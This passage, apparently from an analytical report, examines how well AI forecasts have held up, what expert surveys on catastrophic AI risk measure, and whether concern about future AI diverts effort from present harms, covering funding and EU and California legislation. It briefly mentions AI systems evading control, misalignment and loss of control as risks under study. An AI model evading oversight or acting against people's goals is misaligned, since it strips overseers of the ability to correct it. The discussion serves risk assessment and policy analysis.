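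The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most assume that a recent trend will continue, and METR's estimate influenced the group's conclusions more than anything else. That estimate also surprised the group, which took it to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even its most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group concluded that its model was wrong but couldn't establish why. A result that surprising is also a reason to suspect the measurement, and a true figure near the bottom of METR's range would fit the old model better.

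The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved unevenly. In the spring, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them. The sharp revision came less than three months later. Forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, but a government that bases a law on one of these dates should expect the date to move.

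### Who was wrong, and by how much

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Most company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18.

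| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI finishes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
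| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not yet (most forecasters) | Not yet |

Todd expected more progress than most people did on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too low. In mathematics, he had given only a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a problem of that standing by the end of 2027.

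Most of the large errors in the table concern mathematics and programming, where progress has been fastest. Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median predictions for the end of 2025 were mostly close. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. Forecasters clearly missed on only one test, in cybersecurity, where they expected 62 per cent and models scored 82.

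The errors have not all been in the same direction, either. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's quantitative forecasts and found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the speed they had predicted, which they later revised to about 75 per cent. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A forecaster who responds to the past 18 months by making a large correction to every prediction could easily overshoot.

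People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90 per cent confident would contain the answers to questions about AI's future. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no answer could fall inside more than half of them.

Even allowing for these errors, much more autonomous AI is now more than a mere possibility, because measured trends point toward it and forecasters make predictions about it that others can score within months. Superintelligence is less certain, because forecasting it means extending those trends to kinds of work where models are still weak.

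### How long effects may lag behind capabilities

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, more than half thought that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times as fast within five years. Rendall and colleagues, who cite the survey, also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

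Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and eight years to test and approve. If AI makes design ten times as fast and changes nothing else, the drug takes 8.4 years instead of 12.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn readers not to adopt their view of AI as "normal" technology merely because one new model was disappointing. Their view concerns how people put AI to use, so rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't refute it. AI has not had large effects on GDP or employment so far, which is consistent with their view but also with a sudden change in a few years.

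The lag in adoption offers less protection against the dangers that worry people most. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as it has one, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. A criminal using AI to attack a power grid would not have to wait for wider adoption either. Slow adoption might therefore delay many of AI's benefits more than some of its worst harms.

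### What faster arrival means for catastrophe

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also finds it plausible that those models were already capable enough to cross Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Evidence that AI is arriving sooner raises the overall chance of catastrophe. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by 2030 rises from 20 to 80 per cent, and the chance of disaster if it arrives is 5 per cent. The overall chance then rises from 1 to 4 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about how such a system would behave. It could rise further if a shorter wait left less time for safety research. But if the chance of disaster given arrival were 0.05 per cent, the overall chance would still be only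 one in 2,500. We cannot learn from benchmarks which figure is nearer the truth, and tests of how models behave when their goals conflict with people's have so far relied on invented situations.

### What the experts' 21.5 per cent measures

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. In this three-round Delphi study, held between September and November 2025, participants answered anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own. For each risk, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario with no additional measures against AI risks, and again for one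 in which companies and governments took pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

Experts gave "dangerous capabilities" the highest probability of catastrophic harm, an average of 21.5 per cent under business as usual and 12 per cent with the extra measures. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. A million people is about one in 8,000 of those alive, and $100 billion is about a third of 1 per cent of America's annual economic output. These averages are therefore not estimates of the risk of human extinction. An expert who thought extinction impossible could have answered 21.5 per cent for fear of one extraordinarily expensive cyberattack.

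The figure covers deliberate misuse by people and ordinary malfunctions as well as misalignment, so it does not measure loss of control either. Misalignment also had its own entry, which averaged about 17 per cent under business as usual and 9 per cent with the extra measures. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions, in one case more than 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for 2030.

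An average can also hide deep disagreement. If a fifth of a panel answered 90 per cent and everyone else answered about 4, the average would be roughly 21.5, though nobody gave that answer. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. They acknowledge that their participants are specialists in AI risk without proven records as forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Each participant also had to imagine the extra measures, so the fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent is not an estimate of any particular law's effect.

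### How wording changed the answers

In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. The second figure should have been no higher than the first, since losing control is only one way that AI could cause such a disaster. The answers are also now mainly of historical interest because they predate today's agents.

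Wording affected the dates even more. Rendall and colleagues cite the survey's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. But when researchers were asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why the answers are 69 years apart. Quoting only one of these dates can mislead readers about how soon the researchers expect such AI.

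### Whether such numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of justifying such an estimate and thought all three failed.

- **Induction** works from the frequency of similar events. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because there have been many fires, but AI has never caused human extinction, and people disagree about which past events are similar enough to count.
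- **Deduction** works from an accepted theory. Astronomers can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth from its orbit, but nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave.
- **Subjective judgement** can be valuable when the person making it has a good record on similar questions. For extinction there is no such record.

Track records are a poor way to judge forecasts of very unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance, and another gives each a 0.1 per cent chance. If none of them happens, the second forecaster looks better. But even if the first were right, there would have been a 37 per cent chance of seeing no disasters, so the result is only weak evidence for the second, although their estimates differ tenfold.

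A common reply is that refusing to give a probability still implies one. A government that turns down the $1 million safeguard in the earlier example is acting as if the chance of the loss were below one in a thousand. This is a good reason not to treat an unknown probability as zero. But the government may have refused for another reason, such as doubting that the safeguard would work. And even if every choice implies a probability, that doesn't make a survey average a good estimate of the right one.

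Rough estimates can still show which decisions depend on the probability. Participants in one forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent, according to Saeri and colleagues, while other estimates are well below 1 per cent or above 10. An inexpensive requirement for outside testing could be worthwhile anywhere in that range. Spending several per cent of GDP would not be worthwhile at the lower estimates, because Jones's model, with its units corrected, justifies no spending unless the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent.

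The case that highly autonomous AI will arrive has therefore strengthened more than the case that AI will cause a catastrophe. There are specific reasons to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but estimates of its probability still rest almost entirely on judgement, and they vary too widely to settle the most expensive decisions.

### What the two sides disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the interview series *Lex Fridman Podcast*. They used several language models to break each argument into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to look for the disagreements that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

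| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers often discussed current facts but disagreed about them relatively little. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects capabilities to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks well-behaved AI systems could contain the failures of others. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks people would get no second chance.

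The study has no category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence, so it cannot show how common they are. Some may be counted under its other categories. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, while Yampolskiy's argument implies that this record is weak evidence about a danger that allows only one mistake. Koçak and colleagues classify this as a disagreement about facts, but both men could accept the same history and still disagree about its relevance.

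The small share of disagreement attributed to values should also be interpreted cautiously. The podcast guests were mostly discussing whether AI threatens humanity, and few people would defend extinction. Asking how many years of medical progress people would give up for a slightly lower risk might reveal much more disagreement about values. Two people who both put the risk at 3 per cent could disagree about that trade-off and so vote differently on a pause.

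Evidence will help resolve some of these disputes sooner than others. The forecasts for 2027 can soon be checked. Researchers can test some causal claims now, such as whether one AI system reliably detects another's attempts to evade control. They cannot safely run the experiment that would settle whether people could recover from losing control of a superintelligence, because the loss of control might be permanent.

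## Whether attention to the future takes effort from the present

Researchers do not have to wait for superintelligence to test the disputed claim that concern about it leaves less effort for the harms AI is already causing. Concern is scarce, as Nordmann argued, but critics also have to show that present harms receive less effort than they otherwise would because of concern about future AI. "Effort" could mean public concern, news and political attention, money and researchers' time, or laws, and one of these can shrink while another grows.

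El Louadi makes a strong version of the claim, arguing that policy attention and funding go to safeguards that nobody can design until the dangerous system exists. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue instead that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Officials could stop noticing a problem even if funding to address it stayed the same, so evidence about funding can't settle both claims.

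### What headlines do to public concern

The best evidence is about public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from February to June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons in total. Three groups each read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

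Participants then judged whether AI could cause various existential risks, present harms and benefits, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings. The "earlier experiment" figures come from the first experiment for AI's abilities and from the second for impact and likelihood.

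| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Even the clearest effects were small, since 0.25 is a sixteenth of the distance from 1 to 5. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some will seem to succeed by luck. After they corrected for this, only three results in the table were clearly different from zero: both increases in AI's perceived ability to cause existential harm, and the 0.18 increase in its perceived ability to cause present harms.

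Only the fall of 0.42 fits the distraction claim. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the third experiment. That experiment had more participants, and each rated every outcome, whereas participants in the earlier ones rated one outcome of each kind. But the third experiment included no Britons, so a small effect in Britain is still possible.

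Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, even when they had just read about existential threats. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm as about equal, which is surprising because existential harms could end humanity. Perhaps people use the top of a ten-point scale for anything very bad.

Participants could also give both dangers a rating of 9 instead of choosing between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, which force a choice, but their published test of the distraction claim relies on the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years, and no participant had to set an agenda or a budget. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes appropriately claims only that discussion of long-term risks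 does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

### News, searches and summits

News coverage suggests that talk of extinction has not taken over the public debate. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage from 27 countries into six kinds of risk. Existential risk came fifth, behind societal harms, legal and rights-related harms, cognitive harms and unsafe content, and ahead of environmental harm. In Europe it came fourth. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news reports with the academic papers in a catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT, and found that journalists put more emphasis on tangible social harms. Misinformation, for example, was more prominent in the news than in the papers, where it was the seventh most common risk, mentioned in 46 per cent of them.

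These rankings count against the idea that extinction dominates coverage. But they can't show what journalists would have written about if they had not covered extinction, and a critic could ask why environmental harm, which data centres already cause, came last.

A rough before-and-after comparison is possible for spring 2023. Within ten weeks, campaigners called for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Google searches for "AI ethics" then rose by 1.0 standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies) compared with the months just after ChatGPT's launch. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.5, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Prominent critics of the industry, including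 Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before.

Interest in AI as a whole was growing too, so these increases could hide some displacement. In a regression that controls for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk goes with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects are too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence either way, because the regression assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, and many people who search for copyright aren't thinking about AI.

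Displacement is easier to see at a conference, where the number of sessions is fixed. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to present harms. This division of labour is sensible if ministers give those processes as much time as the summit.

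According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it accepted that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

### Money and researchers

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) together gave about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and the totals count some grants twice, but these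 problems can't account for growth this large.

Foundations that work on present harms spend much less, but their spending has grown too. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. In October 2025, ten foundations announced Humanity AI, which the MacArthur Foundation describes as a five-year, $500 million initiative covering democracy, education, culture, work and security.

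The initiative's pooled fund made its first grants in 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organisations, including the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute. Another $3 million went to a project on how communities can influence AI. The MacArthur Foundation separately gave AI Now $2 million.

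If Humanity AI spends $100 million a year, its share of the combined total falls from 15 per cent to 5 per cent when safety funders' spending rises from $570 million to $1.85 billion. Critics can reasonably object to this, because a richer field can employ more of the experts whom journalists and legislators consult. But the smaller share doesn't mean that money has moved from one cause to the other, since Humanity AI's spending is unchanged. The comparison also leaves out governments, universities and companies, which pay for work on both.

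Most of the new safety money does not seem to have come from other causes. Coefficient Giving's total giving rose by more than 50 per cent in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It also increased its support for the charities GiveWell recommends, most of which work on global health, setting aside $175 million for 2026. Its investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies can also fund malaria prevention, because by default it donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. Manifund reports that these investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

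Coefficient Giving, which gives over $1 billion to AI safety and $175 million to GiveWell's charities, could still have done the reverse. Its other large programmes include global health and farm animal welfare, so those most likely to lose out are people in poor countries and farm animals, rather than the victims of biased software. They can lose out even if no existing programme is cut.

Researchers are scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving's main constraint is its staff's time, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. It wants employees of leading AI companies to start safety organisations, and has given $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. These people would probably have built more capable AI or proved theorems otherwise, so recruiting them takes very little effort away from research on present harms.

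It is more plausible that research on present harms loses students. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford "became fixated on the AI apocalypse". A doctoral student usually writes one thesis, and some who chose to study loss of control might otherwise have chosen algorithmic bias. Counting papers on AI safety wouldn't show whether this happened, because the count could rise whether the researchers came from work on bias or from elsewhere.

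### What legislators passed

California passed laws on both future and present risks from AI in 2025. In September, Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 the year before, signed SB 53, a narrower law on the most powerful models. It requires the largest developers of these models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

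The European Union's record is more mixed. The table combines California's laws with the dates in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July.

| Measure | Main concern | Date |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophe from the most powerful models | In force since January 2026 |
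| California's SB 243 | Harm to users of companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |
| EU rules for the most advanced general-purpose models | Large-scale harms, including loss of control | Enforced since 2 August 2026 |
| EU labelling of chatbots and deepfakes | Deception | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Sexual abuse | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for AI in areas such as hiring, education and border control | Bias and other errors | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
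| EU duties for AI in products such as lifts and toys | Safety | Postponed to August 2028 |

The postponements make job applicants, pupils and asylum seekers wait another 16 months for protection, while enforcement of the rules on loss of control began on time. This difference appears to support the critics, but the regulation gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities responsible for enforcement. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) adds competitiveness as a motive. The rules for advanced models depend less on national authorities because the Commission's AI Office enforces them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that delaying the high-risk duties does not directly affect the office's powers over those models.

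Politicians don't always state all their reasons in a law's preamble, but pressure from businesses would explain the delay better than fear of superintelligence, since that fear is no reason to postpone rules on hiring software.

The same amendment also strengthened some protections against present harms. It banned nudification apps, which generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced this month, covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images because their providers failed to add reasonable safeguards. Another change lets more companies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. Obermeyer's team, for example, needed to know patients' race to find the bias in the health-care algorithm.

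The two kinds of law are more likely to compete for officials' time during enforcement. The AI Office oversees advanced models and also enforces the labelling rules and the bans for some of the systems built on those models. In a report cited by Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030.

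In the United States, the two concerns have sometimes advanced together. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, setting back work on both concerns. Arvind Narayanan, who once made the distraction argument, has since said he was wrong. He thinks campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

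### Whether present concerns crowd out preparation

Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that work on today's failures takes money and talent from harder problems and lets developers call a model safe once those failures stop appearing. Some also think that campaigns against bias made "AI safety" sound partisan to the Trump administration, whose officials then dismissed warnings about extinction as partisan too. They too have to show that concern about present harms reduced the effort put into preparation.

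Spending on AI safety roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, which gives little support to the view that attention to present harms takes effort from future risks. Federal law seems to support that view more. In 2025, Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, while the Hawley–Blumenthal and Sanders–Casar proposals remain bills. But hardly anyone defends fake nude pictures, whereas strict rules for advanced models would be costly for some of the world's most valuable companies. That difference could explain why only the first measure became law, even if Congress had unlimited time. Concern for AI companies also helps to explain Newsom's veto of SB 1047.

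Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could help test the complaint, because one group read only about present harms. But they report estimated effects only for the existential headlines, so their article doesn't establish whether reading about bias makes people worry less about extinction. It may do so even if fear of extinction doesn't reduce concern about bias.

The complaint about partisanship is easier to test. Researchers could describe the same safety-testing requirement to two groups of voters or legislative staff, alone to one group and alongside measures against bias to the other. If the second group supported it less, advocates of measures that serve both concerns would sometimes do better to propose them separately.
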